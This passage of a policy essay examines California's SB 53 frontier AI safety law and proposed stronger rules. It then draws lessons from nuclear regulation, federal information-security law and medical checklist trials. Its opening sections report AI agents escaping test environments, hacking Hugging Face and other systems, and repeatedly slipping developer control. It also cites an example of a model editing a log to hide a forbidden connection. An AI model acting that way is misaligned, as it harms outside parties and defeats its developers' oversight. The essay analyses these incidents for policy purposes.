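The investigation also shows how much enforcement depends on the power to demand records. According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says the rest of its response to his subpoenas was mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. SB 53 would have required few if any reports of these incidents if, like the Hugging Face breach, they fell below its threshold.

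Other states are using similar methods. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about the dangers of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). The FindLaw guide advises companies to avoid writing warnings of this kind. After the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

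According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research.

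The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it meant to run its test in an isolated environment rather than in real-world conditions. The Commission could answer that the agents did act on the live internet, and that only one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. Both readings are plausible. If the companies win, European law will do little to regulate the stage at which developers sometimes run their strongest models with the fewest safeguards. SB 53 avoids this problem by expressly covering internal use.

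### Vague frameworks and missing checks

If the state judges developers by their own frameworks, developers gain by promising little. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 would let a company announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also drop a promise by revising its framework, and because it has 30 days to publish the change, the public might learn of it only after the company has released the affected model.

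The incentive is even worse because the company with the most precise framework is the easiest to sue. The complaint that OpenAI broke SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex followed this pattern. Nolan reported that OpenAI's chief executive had said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. Watchdogs could then ask whether OpenAI had done everything it had promised for that category, a question that a developer without any categories would not have faced.

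Defenders can reply that empty promises can also hurt the developer that makes them. A framework has to address all ten matters in the statute, and anyone can compare it with other developers' frameworks. Large customers may not want to buy from the company with the emptiest one. Vague wording may not protect a developer in a deception case either, since courts applying the Unfair Competition Law ask whether the public was likely to be misled, and a vague but reassuring statement can mislead. These pressures should deter a company from publishing an obviously empty framework. They are less likely to stop all developers from making their promises slightly less specific each year, because no single framework would stand out as vague. A minimum standard for what frameworks must contain would be more reliable.

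ARI's other main objection is that SB 53 provides no systematic check of whether companies keep their promises. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions, so ARI expects the state to act only in fairly egregious cases. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* similarly concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" where verified compliance is needed. It scores SB 53 against ten principles and finds partial alignment on three, vague alignment on five and none on two. The low total is not very informative because some of the principles cover matters SB 53 was never meant to address, such as the ownership of training data. But the analysis is right that the law requires no independent audit.

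Bonta's investigation shows that California can carry out the verification Singer, Bateman and colleagues want once it has a reason to look. In that case, however, the reason was a public attack on another company. Bonta would have no such signal if a company quietly skipped a test.

Illinois's audits should also help California, though not before 2028. The two states' laws require similar frameworks, so if an auditor reports that a company departed from its framework in Illinois, the California attorney general's office will know what to ask for in its next subpoena.

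### Who can safely report

Until then, California relies heavily on insiders, but SB 53's special protection covers few of them. It applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on coding tools and notices that a test was skipped would probably not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

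Employees who qualify get strong protection. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable colleagues. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53 expressly preserves California's general whistleblower law for other staff, including when they report violations of SB 53 itself. The engineer could therefore report the skipped test under that law if the company's framework required the test. But the general law mainly protects people who report that their employer has broken the law, while SB 53 also protects the safety staff it covers when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Under a procedural law, a company can release a dangerous model without breaking any rule, so an engineer outside the safety team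 who reported only that the model was dangerous might have no protection.

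## Whether procedural rules lead to stronger rules

Defenders of procedural requirements can accept a law that lets a company release a dangerous model, provided the gap is temporary. The phrase "while risk science is immature" implies that better rules will follow once people know more. One prediction is that required records will supply the evidence for those rules, and another is that requiring plans and reports will satisfy the public's demand for action and legislators will move on to other issues. California provides an early test of these predictions, and American rules for nuclear reactors and government computers provide longer ones.

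### California from 2024 to 2026

SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went beyond procedural requirements. It would have required safety plans and barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom wrote that the bill might curtail innovation at large companies, and asked experts for advice instead.

SB 53 began in 2025 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that he was adding requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, based on the experts' advice. Eight days earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell,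 2025) reports that technology companies then lobbied against the bill and got it weakened. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 had been in force for about seven months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and none of these incidents triggered the law's reporting duty, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The company had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it.

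Under OpenAI's narrow request, developers would monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face breach well. It would probably not cover a model that hid a forbidden connection from its own developer, as in the earlier example of the edited log, unless the model also threatened someone else's data.

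In September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for outside verifiers and auditors but did not require AI companies to hire them. On September 18 he went further. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave state agencies until November 16 to advise on four changes to the law:

- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large developers
- having outsiders verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
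- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the recent loss-of-control incidents

The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. It went beyond the order's list by recommending both safety standards set by the state and limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

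| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | November 2026 proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety standard | No release with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Each company writes its own | The state sets a baseline |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Company describes its use of outside assessors | Mandatory independent testing during training, development and use |
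| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut down its models | No requirement | Verified shutdown plans, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | More kinds of incident |
| Recursive self-improvement | No specific limit | Company assesses risks from internal use | State power to cap its development and use |

*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The state would not have to decide in advance which models are too dangerous, so an official would only have to recognize an emergency. The baseline standards and the cap on recursive self-improvement are more ambitious. They are substantive rules, and they raise the measurement problems that led people to favor procedural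 ones.

Some important choices remain open. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supporters' comments, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI points out that the report lets the legislature decide who selects and pays the verifiers. That decision will largely determine how independent the verifiers are. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, welcomed a proposal to classify any company that spends heavily on AI research as a "large" developer, whatever its revenue. Without that change, a well-funded laboratory with few customers could avoid the heaviest duties.

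None of these proposals is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January 2027 on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Legislators could still weaken the proposals, as they did with SB 53.

### Whether filings or incidents caused the change

Newsom's order cites nothing that the state learned from a filing under SB 53, although it would be a natural place to mention any filings that had shown officials the law was too weak. The order refers instead to revelations that people had apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI products, and that AI agents had hacked companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed. The governor's November announcement likewise points to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited flaws in outside platforms.

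The timing also fits this explanation, since the first annual summary of incidents is not due from Cal OES until January 2027, two months after the proposals came out.

Confidential filings may still have had some influence. The agency that wrote the November report consulted Cal OES, which receives them. Outsiders can't check what Cal OES passed on, because SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, exempts both incident reports and companies' assessments of internal-use risks from the public records law. If those documents did influence the proposals, that would be the law's best success, but the public couldn't see it because of the exemption.

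Politics mattered too. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a republished CalMatters article, links the order to public alarm over the hacks and to an Anthropic researcher who resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Several industry leaders had also just endorsed the Anthropic chief executive's call for slower development. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate, so he had reasons to respond that had little to do with the quality of the evidence.

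SB 53 probably made the stronger proposals easier to write. It created the legally required frameworks and reports that the order called for outsiders to verify, and it supplied a definition of an incident that could be widened. But SB 1047 had already included outside audits and a shutdown capability, so those ideas did not depend on two years of procedural law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. He has a point on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of a company's controls, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. An escape from a test environment fits that description better than it fits SB 53's.

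The California record supports part of the hopeful prediction. The governor proposed stronger rules within the procedural law's first year, so the law did not prevent him from going further. But the evidence came mostly from accidents that the law failed to capture.

If legislators strengthen the law only after accidents, weak rules may stay in place for years. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of an incident alarming enough to make them revise the law. The chance of four years passing without one is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and developers replace their models many times in four years. The Hugging Face breach did little harm compared with a long blackout, but for some hazards the first accident may be a catastrophe. A law that improves only after accidents will be least useful against those hazards.

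### How nuclear rules changed as measurement improved

Nuclear power shows that rules can improve along with risk science. In the 1960s nobody could estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown with much confidence, so the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on cautious assumptions. Designers had to show that a reactor would cope if its largest cooling pipe suddenly broke, outside power failed and one safety component also failed, but they did not have to say how likely this was. In 1970 the Commission added 18 quality-assurance criteria for areas such as design checks, inspections, audits and records.

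The design rules were substantive because they limited what companies could build, while the quality-assurance rules were procedural. The Commission imposed both before it had a usable measure of overall risk.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first serious attempt at such a measure. His team used probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts start with a fault such as a leak, trace what happens if each safety system works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along each path. As a hypothetical example, if a leak occurred once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling failed one time in 100, this path would lead to a melted core once in 100,000 years. Adding up all the paths, the team estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

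The study proved more useful for identifying the sources of risk than for estimating the total risk. It found that small leaks and human error contributed more than the huge pipe break that the design rules had focused on. But an expert review concluded in 1978 that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation, said it no longer considered the overall estimate reliable.

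Two months later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. In 1977, 18 months before the accident, a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made a similar mistake, but the reactor was at low power and wasn't damaged. The reactor's manufacturer and the regulator both had a record of the Ohio incident, but neither made sure that the operators in Pennsylvania learned from it.

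The accident revived interest in Rasmussen's methods. In 1988 the Commission required plants to be able to withstand a complete loss of alternating-current power, which risk studies had identified as an important route to a meltdown. Its 1995 policy statement called for wider use of probabilistic risk assessment alongside the older design rules. It also said regulators should use the method to relax requirements that were stricter than necessary, and plants later used risk assessments to justify inspecting fewer pipe welds.

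The nuclear case is a better precedent for combining cautious limits with records than for starting AI law with procedure alone. The nuclear regulator started with strict limits because it knew little about the risk, then used better measurements to tighten some rules and relax others. It could refuse a license throughout. California, by contrast, started with plans and reports and is only now considering limits. Nuclear progress was also slow, and 20 years passed between Rasmussen's study and the policy statement, even though engineers could count how often pumps and valves failed.

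### How information-security paperwork persisted

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 is a closer match for SB 53. It required each federal agency to list its computer systems, assess their risks, write security plans, test its controls and report every year. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, had to evaluate the results. The act also provided for minimum security standards, but critics complained for years that agencies showed compliance mainly by producing documents. A House committee gave agencies letter grades based on their yearly reports, which rewarded good reporting at least as much as good security.

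John Streufert, the State Department's chief information security officer, told Congress that over six years the department had spent $133 million on about 95,000 pages of security documents for roughly 150 systems, or $1,400 a page. It then started scanning its computers frequently and scoring each office on the weaknesses found. By the department's own measure, risk fell by almost 90% in a year. Congress's auditors later noted that the scores covered only Windows machines, so the true improvement was probably smaller.

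Some of the paperwork was accurate but had little effect. In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which held background checks on federal employees, reported that 11 of the agency's systems were running without valid security authorization. He recommended that the agency's director consider shutting them down, but they were kept running. In 2015 the agency discovered that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Most of the theft had happened before the November warning, but the inspector general had been reporting serious weaknesses since 2007.

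Congress rewrote the law in December 2014 and gave the Department of Homeland Security power to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. The first directive, in May 2015, gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems. So a stronger rule did arrive after 12 years, but it didn't depend on any advance in risk science. Security experts already knew in 2002 that organizations should fix critical flaws quickly.

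The two histories differ most in who could act on what the records showed. The nuclear regulator could write new rules for reactors itself, while an inspector general could only recommend a shutdown. Cal OES is more like the inspector general. It can receive a report of a dangerous model but can't order the company to fix the model, and someone else has to persuade the legislature to change the law.

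### Slippery slopes and entrenched rules

Some people in industry oppose even procedural rules because they see them as a first step toward overreach. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter laws would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. This reply is sound if policymakers respond mainly to evidence, but they also respond to elections and public fear, and a mixture of these moved Newsom in 2026.

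R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, complains that California Governor Gavin Newsom asked for an empirical basis for AI rules when he vetoed SB 1047, but 18 months later signed an executive order that set stringent standards without one. The order covered the state government's own purchase and use of AI, and SB 53 had been in force for only three months, so the filings SB 53 requires can hardly have led to it. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of Newsom's consistency than as evidence that disclosure leads to overreach.

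A procedural law can also lead to stricter ones without changing anyone's mind about the danger. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh described how in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), using the example of gun registration. Once the state has a list of gun owners, confiscation becomes easier, so some people who had opposed it as impractical may come to support it. A register of frontier models would similarly make it easier to cap them or shut them down. Casper and colleagues' reply does not address this mechanism. Still, easier enforcement is a good reason to adopt a rule that is worth having, and opponents of a bad rule would do better to argue against that rule than against the register.

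The opposite objection is that weak rules become entrenched. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security is one version. Companies also get used to a rule that costs them little and have a reason to defend it against a stricter one. Anthropic supported SB 53 as a set of "practical safeguards" that made companies' existing voluntary practices official, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures*. A legislator who voted for the bill can tell constituents that the problem is under control, even though the leading companies may have changed very little.

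Federal law could make the entrenchment much worse. OpenAI has promoted what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. If Congress copied California's SB 53 and barred states from going further, the state's first attempt would become the national limit. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, says he wants more, including mandatory national safety standards and a way to pause development. But the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage has pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier, The Next Web reports.

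So far, California's procedural rules look more like a step toward stronger rules than an obstacle to them. Anyone who warned in 2025 that SB 53 would be followed by proposals for state standards and shutdown powers was right, though the proposals are not necessarily overreach. The argument that procedural rules become entrenched and keep out stronger ones will look better if the bills fail in 2027, and would look better now if the summer of 2026 had been quiet.

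### Clauses that force a review

Legislators can rely less on accidents to prompt changes by writing a regular review into the law. SB 53 includes a modest version. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine the companies the law covers. The review leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, the one that failed in 2026. A better clause would cover every important definition and require Cal OES to count the serious incidents it hears about that fall outside them.

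A recommendation is also easy to ignore. An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the law lapses if they do nothing. The 2002 information-security act came about partly in this way. Congress had passed a similar law in 2000 with a two-year limit, and as that law ran out, Congress strengthened the requirements and made them permanent. The permanent law had no expiry date to force another review, and Congress took 12 years to replace it.

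Expiry dates are risky when a legislature is deadlocked, because opponents of a rule can wait for it to lapse. A clause that makes the law stricter by default is more useful to people who fear weak rules, while expiry dates are better suited to those who fear overreach.

In 1984, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes in stages by May 1990. Any listed waste still without a standard at the final deadline could no longer go into landfills. Waste companies that might otherwise have fought for delay now needed the agency to finish on time, and it issued the last set of standards as the deadline arrived.

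A state could do the same for AI by banning the release of models above a certain computing threshold from, say, 2029 unless it had adopted baseline safety standards by then. Companies would have a strong reason to share their test data and help write the standards, but also a reason to push for easy ones. This could work well for the security of model weights because experts already know many useful protections. It would be harder for misalignment because nobody yet has a reliable test to base a standard on, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency could choose among treatment methods that engineers had already tested. When the deadline came, the state would have to enforce the ban, postpone it or adopt a standard that it could not show was adequate.

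## What studies of medical checklists found

SB 53 is less than a year old, so it is too early to measure its effect on safety. Medicine has a much longer record with checklists, which are simpler than the safety plans SB 53 requires. Researchers have compared hundreds of thousands of patients treated before and after hospitals adopted one. The best results came from willing teams with training and support, although weak study designs probably exaggerated some of these results. Ontario, Canada, made hospitals publish how often they used the checklist, but this mandate had no clear effect.

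### How the surgical checklist works

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud in three stages: before anesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms who the patient is, which operation they are about to do and where on the body, and whether the patient has had any antibiotics they need. Everyone in the room also says their name and role.

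*Checking In On The Checklist*, by the surgical charity Lifebox, lists the surgical checklist's aims as preventing mistakes that should never happen, making anesthesia safer, reducing infections and improving teamwork. The checklist is supposed to achieve these aims by catching omissions and by making people talk. Antibiotics given before the first cut lower the risk of infection, but a busy team can forget them, and reading the item aloud gives the team a last chance to remember. A junior nurse who has already spoken once may also find it easier to object when the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee.

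A form can record the first of these reasonably well, because the patient either had the antibiotics or didn't, but it can't record whether anyone was listening. If one nurse ticked all 19 boxes alone while the surgeon washed, the form would look the same as one from a team that had stopped and talked.

### Eight hospitals and then a province

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) made the checklist famous. It compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterward, at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate fell from 1.5% (about 56 deaths) to 0.8% (about 32).

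The improvement was very uneven. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (De Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016), a review of 25 studies, gives results for each of the eight hospitals. Five had no statistically significant change in any outcome. Complications fell significantly at the hospitals in Jordan, the Philippines and England, and deaths fell significantly only at those in Jordan and the Philippines. Surgical wound infections at the Philippine hospital fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, so that hospital contributed a good deal to the average.

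Health systems acted without waiting for a second study of this size. Britain's National Health Service began a national program within weeks. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publicly report the share of operations in which they used a checklist. Hospitals there had begun adopting checklists in 2008, but more than a third of those later studied started in April 2010, shortly before reporting began.

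*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist. It covered 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after, almost 30 times as many in total as the eight-hospital study. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

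The Ontario study does not rule out a useful effect, although many people took it to mean that the checklist had failed. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. Because deaths were rare, odds ratios are almost the same as risk ratios here, so the data are compatible with anything from 20% fewer deaths to 3% more. At the earlier death rate, Ontario would have expected about 755 deaths in the three months after adoption, so the interval extends from roughly 150 fewer deaths to about 20 more.

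The interval does exclude a fall in deaths close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues reported. For complications, the interval runs from 0.90 to 1.03, so a fall of more than about 10% is unlikely, whereas the eight hospitals had a fall of 36%. Ontario's complication figures came from administrative records, which miss more complications than a researcher reading patients' charts would, but are much less likely to miss deaths.

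Ontario's patients also had less to gain on average, since about 61% had day surgery and a fifth of the operations were on eyes. But even among emergency patients, who are at much higher risk, deaths fell only from 4.51% to 4.12%, which was again not statistically significant.

### A staggered trial in Norway

Both of these studies compared hospitals with their own past, so it is easy to mistake a background trend for an effect of the checklist. Surgery gets safer over time for many reasons, including better drugs, less invasive techniques and campaigns against infection. If complications were already falling by 10% a year, they would keep falling at a hospital that adopted a checklist even if the checklist had no effect.

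A stepped-wedge trial deals with this by introducing the checklist to every group, but at different times and in random order. For most of the trial, some groups are using the checklist while others are still waiting. A background trend should lower complications in both, but if the checklist works, complications should fall further in the groups using it. The design also suits cases where doctors would think it wrong to deny patients the checklist altogether.

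*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports such a trial in two Norwegian hospitals. The groups were five surgical specialties: orthopedics, heart and chest surgery, neurosurgery, general surgery and urology. After three months of ordinary care, the specialties started using the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart. Staff attended lectures and received written materials.

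Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, counting only the 2,263 later operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. Across all 3,083 operations after the checklist was introduced, including those where the team skipped some or all of it, the rate was 12.4%. This rate is fairer for judging a policy, and it is still more than a third lower than before. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant.

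Haugen and colleagues' trial is the best evidence that the surgical checklist reduces complications, but it is weaker than one would expect from a randomized trial. Orthopedics started using the checklist first, so it supplied 55% of the operations with a fully completed checklist but only 33% of those before the checklist was introduced, and orthopedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty and the date of the operation, and still found that the odds of a complication were about half as high with the checklist. But they did not calculate how similar outcomes were within each specialty, and the trial had only five groups, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

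Teams skipped part or all of the checklist in 820 operations. The published rates imply that about 15% of these led to complications, well below the 19.9% before the trial. Doing part of a checklist may help, or habits may have spread from one operation to the next. But some of the overall fall in complications may have come from changes in the mix of patients rather than the checklist.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

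Intensive care units often give drugs through a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein. Bacteria can follow the tube into the blood. In the Keystone project, more than 100 units in Michigan adopted a five-item checklist: washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, using full sterile barriers, preferring the vein under the collarbone, and removing catheters no longer needed. Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

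The Keystone project, famous as a success for a simple checklist, also included six weeks of coaching by teleconference, workshops every six months, carts stocked with the right equipment, and regular data that let each unit compare itself with others, according to *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013). Staff came to see infections as a shared problem that they could solve.

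The original study had no comparison group, but later research suggests the effect was probably real. One analysis compared 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the region and found that the Keystone hospitals had a larger fall in hospital deaths, though not in deaths within 30 days. In a randomized trial outside Michigan, hospitals that used the program reduced infections faster than the background trend.

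The English government's patient safety agency then tried to repeat Michigan's success with a program called Matching Michigan, which ran from 2009 to 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units that joined in four waves. The infection rate in adult units fell 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days, which was close to Michigan's final rate. In a simple before-and-after study, the program would have looked very successful.

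But the units joined in waves, and researchers found that infections were falling just as quickly in the units still waiting to join. Each new wave started at about the rate the previous wave had reached after its training. Infections that patients had caught outside intensive care, which the program did not target, also fell at the same pace. England was already getting better at preventing these infections, and nobody could show that the program had added to the improvement.

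Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units to find out why. Of the 17 units that took part in the program, one transformed its practice, five used the program to strengthen existing efforts, and 11 changed little. Only two consistently used the checklist while a doctor inserted the catheter, as intended. Several thought it was a form for auditing the work later. One of the researchers had helped lead the program, which makes these lukewarm findings easier to believe.

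Most units followed the recommended hygiene practices anyway, including the two that had not joined. The health department had promoted nearly all of these practices since 2007, so staff in the 11 units that changed little often couldn't see what was new. Many also resented what they saw as another order from above. One nurse said that when hospital executives emailed to demand missing data, staff went "back to just tick boxing".

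In the unit that changed most, staff learned from the new data that their infection rate was far higher than they had expected. A senior doctor then asked experienced nurses to watch catheter insertions and interrupt anyone who broke the rules, and insisted that this included senior doctors. Some other units dismissed their high rates as bad data. One junior doctor said a senior colleague made trainees insert catheters with gloves as their only protective clothing, because that was how he did it.

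### More good practice but no fewer deaths

The largest randomized trial tested a different WHO list, the Safe Childbirth Checklist, which covers 28 practices such as washing hands and giving oxytocin to prevent heavy bleeding. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, matched 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh into 60 pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive the BetterBirth program. Nurses visited to coach the staff, twice a week at first and then less often, for eight months. The trial enrolled 157,689 women.

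After two months of coaching, observers saw birth attendants carry out 73% of 18 measured practices, compared with 42% in the other facilities. But the trial found no effect on its main outcome, which combined stillbirths, deaths of mothers or babies within seven days, and severe complications for the mother. The rate was 15.1% with the program and 15.3% without it. The confidence interval runs from a 17% reduction to an 18% increase, so a modest benefit is possible here too.

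Some of the new habits did not last. Four months after the coaching ended, attendants were carrying out 62% of the practices. Checklist use fell from 57% of admissions to 17%, and prompt use of oxytocin fell from 80% of births to 54%.

Semrau and colleagues suggest that the improvement was too small or in the wrong places. They reject the conclusion that the practices are useless, since each has its own evidence behind it. Even with coaching, proper hand hygiene reached only 35%. Attendants measured blood pressure more often, which can reveal a dangerous condition called pre-eclampsia, but they did not give more magnesium sulfate, the drug that prevents seizures in women with the condition. The program provided no medicines or clinical training, so an attendant whom the checklist reminded to look for a problem could still lack the drug or the skill to treat it.

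*Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, a later analysis of 3,274 observed births, reports that each additional practice was associated with 18% lower odds that the baby was stillborn or died in its first week. This association can't be mostly cause and effect. A rise from 42% to 73% of 18 practices is about 5.6 more practices per birth. If each one multiplied the odds of death by 0.82, the program would have cut them by about two-thirds (0.82^5.6 ≈ 0.33), and the trial would easily have detected that. A more likely explanation is that attendants skip routine steps when a birth is going badly, so an emergency causes both the missing steps and the death.

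### Why the results disagree

| Place | How the checklist arrived | Comparison at the same time? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight hospitals | Hospitals joined a WHO program | No | Deaths 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Ontario | Province required public reporting of use | No | Deaths 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Norway | Specialties accepted an invitation | Yes, in random order | Complications 19.9% to 12.4% in all operations |
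| Michigan | Units joined a supportive network | Not in the original study | Infections 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter days |
| England | Government agency ran a national program | Yes, units still waiting | Infections fell equally in both |
| Uttar Pradesh | Coaches visited willing facilities | Yes, chosen at random | 15.1% with the program, 15.3% without |

The two most dramatic results came from studies with no comparison group. Only four of the 25 surgical checklist studies that de Jager and colleagues reviewed had a concurrent comparison group. Complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18 and rose in one. Hospitals had often introduced teamwork training along with the checklist, so nobody could tell which of the two had helped.

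In one English study in the review, complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8% among orthopedic patients whose teams received the checklist and teamwork training. Complications fell slightly in the comparison group over the same period.

Hospitals that improve are also more likely to publish. Thousands of hospitals have adopted the surgical checklist, and some would have had fewer complications afterward by luck alone. In Ontario, six of 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five such changes, split evenly between better and worse. If just those six hospitals had published their results, the checklist would have looked very effective.

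Comparing operations with and without a completed checklist is also biased, because teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die. The audit *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* found that staff at a neurosurgical center in Nepal did not fill in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations. The group with completed checklists therefore leaves out many of the sickest patients, which makes the checklist look more effective than it is.

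Pooling the studies doesn't remove these problems. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) assessed three meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) of the WHO surgical checklist. All three associated the checklist with fewer complications and roughly a quarter fewer deaths. But most of the underlying studies were observational, and the meta-analyses had flaws in how they combined results and checked for missing negative studies. González Mariño rated overall confidence in all three as "critically low", the bottom grade of a standard scale. This rating means the pooled figures are unreliable, though the checklist may still work.

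Some observational evidence is stronger. The Scottish Government's *Fall in post-surgical deaths* describes a study of 6.8 million operations, which found that deaths after surgery in Scotland fell by 36.6% after hospitals introduced the checklist in 2008. Infection Control Today reports that deaths did not fall in the same way among patients who had no surgery, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is unlikely to explain the drop. But the checklist was part of a national safety program, whose other measures may have contributed, and better surgical techniques would also have helped only surgical patients.

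Real differences between hospitals probably explain part of the disagreement. A checklist can prevent only the omissions that a team would otherwise make. Among the studies that de Jager and colleagues reviewed, three-quarters of those in developing countries found significantly fewer deaths, and by their count none of those in developed countries did. This slightly overstates the contrast, because their table includes a Dutch hospital where the odds of death fell by 15% after adjustment for differences between patients. Still, many items on the list had been standard practice in North American hospitals for years.

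The evidence from poorer countries is thinner than this suggests. In an Indian randomized trial of 700 abdominal surgery patients in the same review, deaths fell from 10% to 5.7%, a difference of about 15 deaths if the two groups were equal in size. *Interventions to reduce postoperative mortality in low- and middle-income countries* (Phelan, Agbeko, Aregawi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 randomized trials and found four in which deaths fell significantly. None of the four tested a surgical checklist. In one, hospitals in Senegal and Mali reviewed maternal deaths and adopted better practices after cesarean births, which is closer to learning from incident reports than to following a list.

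### Doing the checklist or ticking it

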